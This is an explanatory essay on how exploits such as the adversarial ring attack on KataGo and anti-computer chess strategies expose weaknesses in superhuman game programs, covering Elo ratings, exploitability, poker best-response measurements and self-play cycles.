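# What exploits found after release in famous game-playing AIs show about testing for generality

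## How game programs are built, tested and called superhuman

Computer programs have beaten the best human chess players since 1997, and later programs did the same at Go and some video games. Several of these programs later lost to strategies their testers had never tried. Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, won 14 of 15 games against the kind of Go program that top professionals normally cannot beat. The Financial Times placed him one level below the top amateur rank.

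That program, JBXKata005, runs a customised version of KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. *Human games*, a page of game records from FAR AI, the research group behind the work, lists JBXKata005 as the strongest bot then playing on the online server KGS. The winning method came from a second program, which Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained only to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). Pelrine, a co-author, studied its games and learned to surround a large ring of the opponent's stones. Pelrine played without computer help, and captured the ring even in the one lost game, but there the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

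A strategy like this is an exploit, meaning that a player can repeat it to beat the program through one specific weakness rather than through better play overall. Knowing how these programs choose their moves and how people measure their strength helps explain why testers can miss one.

### Two families of program

The older design has two parts, which Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) calls the search function and the evaluation function. The search function tries the available moves from the current position, then the replies to each, and so on to some depth. The evaluation function scores how good each position at the end of these lines is. The program then works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself (the minimax rule), and plays the move with the best guaranteed outcome. Plaat traces the scheme to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue,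 which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, still used it.

In a classical engine, people write the evaluation. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, take apart Stockfish, an open-source chess engine that won the main computer championship in 2016. Its value for a position $s$ was a weighted sum,

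$$v(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + w_2\phi_2(s) + \dots + w_n\phi_n(s),$$

where each $\phi_i$ is a feature that chess players would recognise, such as material, pawn structure, king safety or a trapped piece, and each weight $w_i$ came from a mixture of manual and automatic tuning. A shortcut called alpha-beta pruning let the search skip any branch that provably could not change the choice. A prepared book supplied the opening moves, and a precomputed table supplied perfect play once six or fewer pieces remained. The engine searched about 70 million positions a second. Beyond what it could calculate, it knew about chess what its developers had thought to put in.

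The newer family learns its evaluation by self-play, that is, by playing against current or past copies of itself. AlphaZero, the program that Silver and colleagues built at the company DeepMind, is the standard example. Its neural network takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability $p$ for each move, and a value $v$, its estimate of the final result on a scale from −1 (loss) to +1 (win). Training runs in a loop:

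1. The network starts with random parameters, and the program plays both sides of a game.
2. Before each move the program runs 800 simulated continuations. This procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has so far tried seldom. It produces a new set of move probabilities, $\pi$, usually better than the network's first guess.
3. The game ends with a result $z$. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

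$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

4. The updated network plays the next games.

The first term in the loss pulls the network's predicted value towards the game's actual result, the second pulls its move choices towards those of the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. The developers supplied almost no knowledge of the game apart from the rules. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess and 21 million of Go.

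A classical engine lacks the knowledge its developers overlooked, while a self-play network has no direct experience of positions that its own games never reached. Silver and colleagues point out that the minimax search used in classical engines carries the largest evaluation error up to the top of the tree, while AlphaZero's search averages over many evaluations, so errors tend to cancel. But errors cancel only when they point in different directions, so if a network misjudges a whole type of position in the same way, averaging over a thousand examples of that type will not help much.

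A trained network can also play without search, by choosing moves directly from the probabilities it assigns them. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, which play the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, don't use tree search. KataGo's search is adjustable and is measured in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network they attacked plays like a weak professional with no search and surpasses the best humans somewhere above 128 visits. A claim about KataGo's strength therefore means little without the visit count.

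The families have since merged. In version 16.1, released in 2024, the Stockfish project removed the last of its handwritten evaluation code, leaving a neural network to evaluate positions.

### How a program earns the word

The most public form of evidence is the showmatch, a short series of games against chosen human experts. AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in March 2016. Plaat recalls that specialists had expected such a result to be at least ten years away. Showmatches have too few games to estimate a program's win rate precisely. ELF OpenGo, another Go program, won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, but Wang and colleagues calculate that its true win rate could still be as low as 83% (the lower end of a 95% confidence interval). The same calculation for AlphaGo's 4–1 gives a range from about 28% to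 over 99%. Both estimates apply only if future opponents play like the ones in the match.

Matches between programs solve the shortage of games. AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish at a minute a move, winning 28 and drawing 72. Engine developers run such matches routinely. The Stockfish project rated version 19, released in 2026, by playing it against version 18, and reports that it won more than three times as many pairs of games as it lost. Testing against an earlier version detects small improvements very well, but it is less likely to turn up a strange strategy, because the two programs search for good moves in much the same way.

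On a ladder, such as the ranking on KGS, a program plays whoever turns up. Its opponents are more varied, but Wang and colleagues warn that players there concentrate less than in tournaments and that some may be cheating with programs of their own. More important here, they also warn that human players can face the same bot repeatedly and adjust, while the bot stays the same. A weakness found in a frozen version, meaning a system that does not learn or change between games, will still be there in the next game, whereas a human champion who lost to a trick would presumably study it.

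A pre-release test here means any evaluation that developers run before the public or outside experts can freely play or use the system. AlphaGo's showmatch counts, because DeepMind decided who played and for how many games. An open-source engine's tournament games usually don't count, because the public can already use the engine freely by then.

Elo ratings put all these results on one scale. They are numbers fitted to results so that the gap between two players predicts their score. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has $R_B$, then A's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is

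$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

When a player rated 2600 meets one rated 2400, the exponent is −200/400, or −0.5, and the stronger player's expected score is 0.76. The official table of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the same figure for gaps of 198 to 206 points. To update a rating, FIDE multiplies the difference between the actual and expected score by a factor, which is 10 for players who have reached 2400. If the weaker player wins, that player therefore gains 10 × (1 − 0.24), or 7.6 points. The scale has no natural zero, so only the gaps between ratings carry information.

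The formula gives each player a single number, on the assumption that whoever is stronger against one opponent is stronger against all of them. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* that when results are cyclical, as in rock-paper-scissors, the ratings depend on who plays whom.

For Go programs this assumption carries a lot of weight, because much of the evidence that a given version is superhuman is indirect. Wang and colleagues set out their own estimate for KataGo link by link:

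- They start from ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record and assume that it would win at least 90% of games against the top human, then rated 3845. That puts it at 4245 or more.
- ELF OpenGo's final version was about 150 points stronger than the one in those games, which gives 4395. An early KataGo network was slightly stronger again at equal search, so they give it the same figure.
- The newer network that they attacked, playing without search, won 27 of 3,200 games against the early one with 1,600 visits. From this result, and from the effect of extra visits on strength, they place it at about 2738.
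- With 512 visits the same network gains some 1,760 points and reaches 4500, more than 600 above the best human.

The formula converts that last gap into a predicted score of about 98% against the world's top player. Only the first link in the chain involves human opponents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis assumes Elo is transitive at high levels of play, and that 20 straight wins do not fully justify the 90% figure. The chain seems a reasonable way to estimate how KataGo would do against professionals playing normal Go, and it leaves a wide margin for error, but it does not apply to opponents who play in other ways.

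Even several kinds of test can miss a weakness. FAR AI later built a Go program around a different type of neural network. FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* describes how the group tested the program's strength through games against KataGo, open play on KGS and commissioned games with professionals. The group estimated that the program was just short of superhuman, but it still lost consistently to an adapted version of the ring attack.

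Some Go players conclude that the label "superhuman" is wrong. The forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues this on the ground that strong humans can beat the strongest programs. Much of the disagreement is about which opponents count. KataGo with search is far stronger than any human when its opponents play as they would against each other, but not when they have prepared specifically for KataGo. Below, "superhuman" refers to strength against the first kind of opponent, which is the more usual sense.

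### New to whom, and how new?

A program that meets an untried strategy has to generalize. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019), then a researcher at Google, informally defines generalization as the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before. He distinguishes two kinds, using terms that many people now use. System-centric generalization requires only that the situations be new to the learning system, while developer-aware generalization requires that they be new to its developers as well.

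The stricter notion of generality matters for game programs because developers can build their own knowledge into them. Stockfish had a feature for trapped pieces because its developers knew about them, so they deserved much of the credit when it handled one well. Chollet makes a similar point about learning systems, in which developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data.

Chollet also grades generalization by how much the new situation differs from the old ones. Programs that face no uncertainty, such as one that plays noughts and crosses by checking every possible game, rank below the lowest grade.

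| Degree | Chollet's other name for it | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | "robustness" | New cases from a known distribution, within one task or a well-defined set of tasks | Telling cats from dogs in unseen photographs, after training on many similar ones |
| Broad | "flexibility" | A wide category of related tasks, including situations the developers could not foresee | A robot that can make coffee in any kitchen |
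| Extreme | "generality", when the range is that of human experience | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | Humans |

Chollet's "robustness" is about handling new cases from a familiar source, so a system can have it while still failing on rare cases. This reference uses the word in the stricter sense common in research on attacks, where it means holding up in the worst case that an opponent or user can bring about. (Exploitability, a measure from game theory, measures how far a player falls short of that.) KataGo is robust in Chollet's sense, because it handles new positions from ordinary games better than any human, but not in the stricter sense, because it loses to an amateur who knows about the ring. A weakness that seldom comes up has little effect on average results, but an opponent who knows about it can make it come up in every game.

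"Generality" here means the ability to handle new kinds of situation that neither the system nor its developers prepared for. This follows Chollet's developer-aware notion but does not require the full range of human tasks, so a program can be more or less general within a single game. A win record in Go covers only the opponents who played, and those opponents helped decide which positions came up. The record may therefore not be a fair sample of the game, even though the rules and board are fixed. This leaves open how much a record of wins shows about situations that nobody tested.

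## Theory: why a high win rate says little about the worst case

Suppose a program plays $n$ games and loses none of them. If it has the same chance $p$ of losing each game, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound on the loss rate:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Games played without a loss | Upper bound on the loss rate |
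|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

(Wang and colleagues get 17% instead of 14% for ELF OpenGo's 20 wins because they use a two-sided interval.) About 300 games without a loss would lower the bound to 1%, but only for opponents like those the program has already faced.

Suppose a program loses from only one type of position, which comes up by chance once in 100,000 games. A tester who plays 10,000 ordinary games has about a 10% chance of seeing it, and would need about 300,000 games for a 95% chance. The program's average win rate is 99.999%, but an opponent who knows the position and can steer the game there wins every time.

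Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured a gap of this kind outside board games. They trained agents to keep a simulated human body standing, using fewer than 300,000 practice runs. When the body started in random poses, the typical agent fell about once in 110,000 runs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, a tester choosing poses at random would need more runs than the training had used. The researchers then trained a second network on the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the agent to predict which starting poses were dangerous. Testing the poses it rated most dangerous typically produced a fall within about 33 runs.

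All of those poses came from the same range as the random ones, so the test was fair to the agent. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures, as Uesato and colleagues acknowledge. Random testing was also a poor guide for choosing between agents, because 36 of the 50 versions they compared never fell during it and so could not be ranked against each other. In a board game, the opponent can steer play toward the agent's failures because it chooses half the moves.

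### Exploitability

Game theorists measure the worst case directly. Take a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever one side wins the other loses. Let $\sigma$ be the program's strategy and $\tau$ the opponent's, let $u(\tau, \sigma)$ be the opponent's expected payoff, and let $v$ be the value of the game, meaning the payoff the opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The best response $b(\sigma)$ is the strategy that scores highest against $\sigma$, and the exploitability $\varepsilon(\sigma)$ is what it earns beyond the value of the game:

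$$b(\sigma) = \arg\max_{\tau} u(\tau, \sigma), \qquad \varepsilon(\sigma) = u(b(\sigma), \sigma) - v$$

*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) expresses the same quantity from the program's side, as the value of the game minus the program's worst-case payoff. The two expressions are equal because the players' payoffs sum to zero.

In rock-paper-scissors, if a win counts as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is 0. A player who always chooses rock has an exploitability of 1, because paper wins every time. A player who chooses rock half the time and the other two a quarter each has an exploitability of 0.25, because paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. A player who chooses all three with equal probability has an exploitability of 0. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can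 gain by changing strategy alone. In a zero-sum game, each strategy in such a pair is unexploitable.

An unexploitable strategy is not always the one that wins most. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, point out that in rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock, even though that player is easy to beat. Exploitability measures how well a strategy performs against the opponent that is worst for it, whereas a league table mostly measures how much it wins against ordinary opponents.

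Calculating exploitability exactly means working backwards through the whole game tree, as in minimax search, except that the program's strategy is fixed. This is easy for noughts and crosses. For two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with fixed bet sizes, Johanson and colleagues counted about 9 × 10<sup>17</sup> states, which would take ten years to examine at three billion a second. They cut the work to 76 days of processor time by grouping states that look the same to an onlooker and merging equivalent cards. Go has about 10<sup>172</sup> states, so a similar reduction would still leave the calculation impractical.

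Even an exact exploitability figure would be of limited use for Go or chess. These games involve no chance or hidden information, so against a program that always makes the same move in the same position, one winning line is enough to win every game. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program with a single obscure losing line would therefore have the same exploitability as one that always resigns. They propose asking how hard the exploit is to find, for instance by measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that KataGo must have weak spots because nobody can compute perfect play in Go, and that what matters is how hard they are to find.

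Training an opponent against the program also gives a lower bound on its exploitability. Once the program is frozen, it behaves like part of the environment, so finding a best response becomes an ordinary learning problem with a single learner. The learned strategy is legal, so it cannot score higher than the true best response. Timbers and colleagues attacked their own version of AlphaZero this way. A failed attack gives no upper bound, because the opponent may have trained badly.

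### What poker researchers measured

Poker is the game where researchers have best been able to compare match results with the worst case. Its hidden cards and betting make exploitability a matter of degree, which researchers measure in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. On this scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750, and a professional hopes to win at least 50 from a weaker opponent.

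Johanson and colleagues calculated the exact exploitability of seven limit hold'em programs from the 2010 computer poker competition. The top-ranked program, Rockhopper, beat Hyperborean by only 3 units a hand. But in the worst case, against a best response, Rockhopper would have lost 300 units a hand and Hyperborean 135.

The same research group later came close to eliminating the worst case. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes Cepheus, a program trained by counterfactual regret minimisation. In this method, two copies of an algorithm play each other repeatedly. At every decision point, the algorithm records its regret for each action, which is roughly how much more it would have earned by choosing that action. It then chooses actions with high regret more often. Over time, the average of each copy's strategies approaches a Nash equilibrium.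 This is also self-play, but with a mathematical guarantee about exploitability. Cepheus used a faster variant, in which the latest strategies did well enough without averaging.

Cepheus ended with an exploitability of 0.986. At that level, someone who played the best response for 12 hours a day for 70 years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. With a nearly perfect opponent available, Bowling and colleagues could compare how older programs did in ordinary play with how they would do against a best response (all figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand):

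| Program | Average loss to Cepheus | Loss to a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Polaris 2008 | 22.2 | 235 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |

Polaris 2008 narrowly beat professional players. Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than Polaris against Cepheus, though the margins of error overlap, but it was almost twice as exploitable. Between 2011 and 2012, exploitability fell by almost two thirds with no visible gain in play.

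The solution took 900 years of processor time and almost 11 terabytes of storage because the method keeps figures for every decision point in the game. No-limit hold'em, in which players may bet any amount, has more than 10<sup>160</sup> decision points, so the leading competition programs of the time solved a smaller version. They treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes, then used that solution in the real game.

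Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four of these programs with a simple opponent they call local best response. This opponent looks up how the program would act with each of the 1,326 possible hands, then compares these actions with the program's actual bets to infer which hands the program probably holds. It looks only one action ahead, picking the action with the highest expected return assuming nobody will bet again.

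This crude opponent won about 3,300 units a hand from the least exploitable program, Act1, and about 5,000 from the most exploitable. Lisý and Bowling concluded with 97.5% confidence that every program's exploitability was above 3,180 units a hand, more than four times what it would lose by folding every hand. In the 2016 competition, the top three programs had beaten one another by fewer than 24 units a hand. Act1 had lost to Slumbot, another of the tested programs, although Slumbot was more exploitable. Most of the loss came from the programs treating different hands as the same.

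Another test shows that a weak attack can make an exploitable program look safe. The program distinguished every hand but had trained with very few bet sizes. Local best response lost 536 units a hand when it used only those bet sizes, although an exact best response under the same restriction would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403 units a hand.

These figures assume an opponent who can look up the program's whole strategy, and Johanson and colleagues doubt that anyone without that knowledge could win as much. That is somewhat reassuring for a program that its owners keep private, but much less so for one like KataGo, which anyone can download and query as often as they like. Poker's hidden cards also make its programs harder to train well, so the gap may not be the same size in Go. Still, I think that in any large game, close results between strong programs are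 almost no evidence of how far each is from perfect play.

### Why self-play can leave weaknesses in place

In an idealised form, self-play does find such weaknesses, since a program that has one could learn to exploit it against itself. In fictitious play, a procedure from 1951, each player repeatedly adopts a best response to the other's average play so far. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) recounts.

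Programs like AlphaZero train against recent versions of themselves instead of an average over their whole history. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that does this and always finds the best reply goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the one before, but none is less exploitable. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) states that simple self-play generally cycles, diverges or behaves chaotically in games with hidden information.

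Sources disagree on whether self-play always converges to a Nash equilibrium in games such as chess and Go, where both players see everything. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, states that it provably does. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives a counterexample in which each player always adopts a best response to the other's latest strategy and their strategies never settle.

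The difference seems to lie in what counts as a best response. The counterexample depends on replies that are best in the positions the game actually reaches but not in others. It would not work if the replies had to be best in every position. That requirement is hard for a real program to meet, because its own games do little to improve its play in positions they don't reach.

Real self-play falls short of the ideal in other ways. Training stops after a finite number of games, and a neural network estimates the value of most positions from others that look similar. The network's opponent is a close copy that probably makes the same mistakes, so neither side exploits them. Wang and colleagues note that self-play will tend to have found the easy exploits already. The remaining exploits are those self-play was bad at finding, but they may not be hard for others to find.

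Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, identify the assumption behind ordinary self-play: if each new version beats the last, it also beats all the earlier ones. That holds when results are transitive. When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, they are non-transitive. To separate the two cases, let $\phi(x, y)$ be positive when player $x$ has the advantage over $y$, and negative when $y$ does. A game is purely transitive if every player has a rating $f$ such that

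$$\phi(x, y) = f(x) - f(y),$$

and purely cyclic if each player's advantages and disadvantages average out to zero over all opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of this kind is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play makes steady progress on the first and can go round in circles on the second.

They also point out that any finite set of players may hide a cycle. Someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was simply better. Only seeing scissors would correct that conclusion, however many more games rock and paper played.

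### Why one rating cannot describe a cycle

Elo ratings keep only the transitive part. Turning the Elo formula round, an expected score of $E$ corresponds to a rating gap of

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10}\frac{E}{1-E}.$$

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained loses to amateurs, yet it won over 97% of its games against KataGo running with enough search to be superhuman. In the Elo system, a 97% score corresponds to a lead of about 604 points. Since KataGo with that much search is stronger than the best human, the adversary's rating would have to be more than 604 points above that person's, and it should beat them at least 97% of the time.

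Elo ratings can still mislead when they are fitted to all the results together. In a simplified version, KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary and the adversary beats KataGo, each 97% of the time and over the same number of games. Each player wins half its games overall, so Elo gives all three the same rating and predicts an even contest for every pairing. The adversary would be rated 604 points above KataGo if it played only KataGo, and 604 points below the amateurs if it played only them.

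*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites earlier work that also found cycles among Go programs and in the results of human chess players. It shows that adding near-copies of a player can distort everyone's ratings, which matters when developers test mostly against earlier versions of the same program. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo misrepresents even some games without cycles, where the players have a clear order.

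### Do cycles disappear among strong players?

A defender of win rates could still argue that cycles occur mostly in weak play. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose a similar picture, in which a game is shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The shape is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, wide in the middle, and narrow again near perfect play. If Go has this shape, results between very strong programs should be mostly transitive.

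Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies. In their construction, each player first places stones on one half of the board in an order that encodes an identity number, and reads the other player's number from the other half. Both then look up in a table who is supposed to win, and the loser resigns. Half the board has room for 180 stones, enough to encode about 1,000 bits, and the table can contain any pattern of results, including a cycle through all the identity numbers. Nobody trying to win would play like this, so the theorem proves that the spinning top is very wide in the middle, but not that it narrows higher up.

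They rely on experiments to show the narrowing. In most of their games, they created about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying the search depth and the random choices, and included some that tried to lose. They then found the mixture of players that none of the others could beat on average, set its members aside as the top cluster, and repeated this with the remaining players. The clusters were largest at middle skill levels and smaller towards the weakest and strongest play. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with most of the cycles at middle ratings.

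The evidence for Go itself is thin because the experiments used boards of 3×3 and 4×4 points, while the full game uses 19×19. Even on the 3×3 board, the strongest cluster contained more than one kind of player. The sample also came from ordinary search programs, none of which had trained to beat a particular opponent, so a method like this would probably miss an exploit such as the ring attack, as testers did for the same reason.

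Wang and colleagues present their results as evidence against expecting transitivity among very capable programs. In the simplest version of the spinning-top model, every player in a higher layer beats every player in a lower one, so any cycle must fit inside one layer. This version cannot be right for Go, because it would put KataGo in the same layer as amateurs and an adversary that amateurs beat. Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser version for their data. It requires only that each cluster as a whole does at least as well as those below it, so a player can still lose to someone in a lower cluster.

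The hypothesis could also still hold if KataGo is in a fairly wide part of the top. The top narrows towards perfect play, and a program can be far stronger than humans without being close to perfect. This explanation seems plausible, but it means the hypothesis no longer offers reassurance, because a developer whose program beats every human could not tell how much of the narrowing was still to come.

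In experiments by Czarnecki and colleagues, learners that trained against a small population of opponents went round in cycles, while those with a large enough population nearly always reached the strongest strategies. Plain self-play amounts to a population of one, which they say is part of why AlphaStar's developers trained it against a league of opponents. How large the population must be depends on the width of the widest layer the learner has to pass through, and they acknowledge that there is no simple way to find that width without working through the entire game tree.

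## Expert match play: anti-computer chess

From the 1980s until about 2010, chess masters searched by hand for engine weaknesses that ordinary games seldom expose. They steered games into positions that engines evaluated poorly, an approach players called anti-computer chess. The same methods worked against many engines because nearly all of them combined a search of limited depth with an evaluation that mostly counted pieces and space.

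### Why engines misjudged blocked positions

A ply is one move by one side. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reported that Fritz, ChessBase's commercial engine, searched about 16 plies ahead. A plan that needs ten moves to succeed takes about 20 plies, which was deeper than Fritz could search, so the engine had to judge the plan by evaluating a position partway through it.

These evaluations were least reliable when the pawns were locked together across the board. A rook needs an open file (a column without pawns) to attack the opponent. Without one it may be useless, but a classical evaluation still valued it at roughly five pawns. In the extreme case, the side with less material has a fortress, a position that the other side cannot break into.

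Searching deeper does little to correct the error. Suppose an engine's evaluation puts it three pawns ahead in a position that is really a draw. Every quiet line it examines ends with the same material on the board, so minimax returns +3 at both 8 and 16 plies. A player can claim a draw after both sides have made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. But that takes 100 plies, so a 16-ply search doesn't reach the draw until each side has made about 42 such moves, and any pawn move restarts the count.

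In *More on computers and humans*, Mackenzie (2008) describes a drawn game against Fritz 7, which was running at reduced strength. Mackenzie blundered and twice lost a rook for a lesser piece, but the engine then let the pawns lock. It shuffled its pieces until move 94, pushed a pawn, shuffled until move 142, pushed another, and drew on move 192. The newer Fritz 9, at full strength and with fifteen minutes to think, still evaluated a position from that game as 2.6 pawns better for the side with more material.

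Blocked positions were the best-known weakness, but *Man Versus Machine* (Müller and Schaeffer, 2018) also lists endgames, sacrifices that bring a lasting positional advantage, and permanently trapped pieces. In quiet positions, where there was little to calculate, engines often made aggressive moves that weakened their own side.

### The specialists at The Hague

In the Aegon tournaments, held in The Hague from 1986 to 1997, every game paired a human with a program, which gave players regular practice against computers. The team scores below for 1988 and 1993 come from Müller and Schaeffer, and those for 1997 come from Hartston (1997), in *Chess*. The 1996 score and the best human result for 1988 come from the Chesspedia, an online encyclopedia.

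| Year | Humans | Computers | Best human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 53 | 43 | 6 out of 6 |
| 1993 | 93½ | 98½ | 5½ out of 6 |
| 1996 | 137½ | 162½ | 6 out of 6 |
| 1997 | 148½ | 151½ | 6 out of 6 |

The human team fell behind, but its best players still scored almost perfectly. Hartston describes the 1997 winner, the Israeli grandmaster Yona Kosashvili, as playing "no-risk anti-computer chess". A perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks, because if 50 people each play six games with an even chance of winning each and no draws, the chance that at least one wins all six is about 55%. Conditions were also loose. Mader and miK (1997), in a newsgroup discussion, mention people chatting with the programs' operators during games. They also mention a computer expert with a respectable rating of 2200 who scored only 1½ out of 6, so knowing about computers was not enough. Müller and Schaeffer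 conclude that the tournaments were not a valid experiment, because both line-ups changed from year to year.

David Bronstein's results are more convincing, because they improved after he changed his method. He had played for the world title in 1951, but at the 1990 event he lost two of six games, one of them to Hitech, a program from Carnegie Mellon University. In 1992 and 1993 he scored 11½ out of 12. Most specialists tried to keep the position dull and closed, but Bronstein aimed for complications. He gave up a pawn so that the engine's evaluation favoured its own side, and attacked its king while it overrated its position. In a 1993 game Hitech let one of its rooks get trapped in the middle of the board. Material was level by the usual count, but Hitech lost ten moves later.

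Darryl Johansen, an Australian master, used the more conventional approach in 1991 against Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue. He closed the centre on move 7, which left Deep Thought, playing Black, with only one active plan, to advance its f-pawn two squares. It made waiting moves instead and lost in 37 moves. Standard anti-computer tactics could also fail. In 1995 Susan Polgar, soon to be women's world champion, steered a game into an endgame, where engines were supposed to be weak, and lost.

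In these years, humans could beat programs without using an exploit. Four American grandmasters beat four leading programs 13½–2½ at the first Harvard Cup in 1989 because they were better players. As engines improved, greater skill became a less likely explanation for a human win, especially when the player had planned the win around a known weakness.

### World champions with a plan

Garry Kasparov lost the first game of his 1996 match with Deep Blue, studied the program's weaknesses as the match went on, and won three of the remaining five games. For the 1997 rematch, he prepared an anti-computer style from the start. In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, Kasparov wrote that the accepted advice was to avoid early confrontations, play slowly, and wait for the machine to make positional mistakes. By his account, this worked perfectly in the first game but did not work again.

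*Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by Schaeffer and Plaat, describes the match, which Deep Blue won 3½–2½. In game 1 Kasparov gave up a rook for a lesser piece and a pawn, a trade that engines typically misevaluated, and won without moving a piece past the fourth row. In game 2 he again chose a closed opening, but Deep Blue outplayed him, and he resigned in a position that analysts later found to be a draw. After three draws, he lost the last game in 19 moves because of a mistake in an opening he seldom played.

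Kasparov had prepared for an outdated version of the program. Its developers had spent much of the intervening year improving its evaluation of the positions that computers were known to play badly. To help with this and test the program before the match, they hired the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, one of the most successful anti-computer players, who had gone unbeaten in his first 19 Harvard Cup games against computers. Playing anti-computer chess also put Kasparov at a disadvantage, because it took him away from the positions he played best.

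Vladimir Kramnik had much better access when he played Deep Fritz in Bahrain in 2002. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, ChessBase had to freeze the program several months beforehand and give Kramnik that exact version, after which only its opening preferences and hardware could change. *BrainsinBahrain website replies to Kasparovchess website questions* (Laight, 2001) records that the organisers had already sent him a copy in August 2001, when they still planned to hold the match that year. Kramnik won two of the first four games and drew the others, in what ChessBase called demonstrations of anti-computer chess.

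Kramnik then blundered away a piece in game 5. In game 6 he sacrificed material for an attack, which suited the engine, and resigned in a position he could still have defended. In game 7 he reached another typical anti-computer position but could not exploit it, and ChessBase (2002) reported that he ended up defending for a draw. The match finished 4–4. Even with a frozen version of the engine to study at home, Kramnik had to play dozens of accurate moves to turn a position it misevaluated into a win.

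The clearest example of anti-computer chess from this period is game 3 of Kasparov's November 2003 match against X3D Fritz, a version of Fritz. Kasparov advanced a pawn on move 6 to close one side of the board, and by move 12 he had a chain of pawns deep in Black's position. Mueller, the Müller of *Man Versus Machine*, points out in his annotations that Fritz helped by closing the centre itself. Black's correct plan was again to advance the f-pawn, which Fritz never moved. Kasparov won a pawn, moved his king to safety and slowly repositioned his pieces for an attack. Fritz's operators resigned on move 45, although the engine's evaluation still had White only about a pawn and a half ahead, according to ChessBase.

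The Washington Times (2003) compared this with a 1948 game in which Paul Keres, playing Black with nearly the same pawn structure, beat Samuel Reshevsky. The structure was therefore playable for someone who understood it. But reaching such a position did not guarantee a win. Kasparov had also got the closed position he wanted in the previous game and lost, according to ChessBase's *X3D Fritz wins game two after Kasparov blackout*. The match ended 2–2.

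### How often it worked

Annotators reprint games like Kasparov's win, so a collection of famous games cannot show how often the method succeeded. The statistician Jeff Sonas looked at larger sets of results. In *How (not) to play chess against computers*, Sonas (2003) reports that computers had done poorly in the King's Indian and Sicilian defences, which were supposed to suit them because they lead to sharp tactics, and unusually well in two slower openings, the French Defence and the Ruy Lopez. He allowed that there might be too few games to establish the pattern.

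Playing style seemed to matter more. Among 30 leading players, those who seldom beat humans by sacrificing material did better against computers than their ratings predicted. They included Benjamin and the Dutch grandmaster John van der Wiel. Kasparov, who sacrificed at least about twice as often as the average grandmaster, performed at least 200 rating points below expectation. Restraint may not have been the cause, since Benjamin and van der Wiel had also practised a lot against machines.

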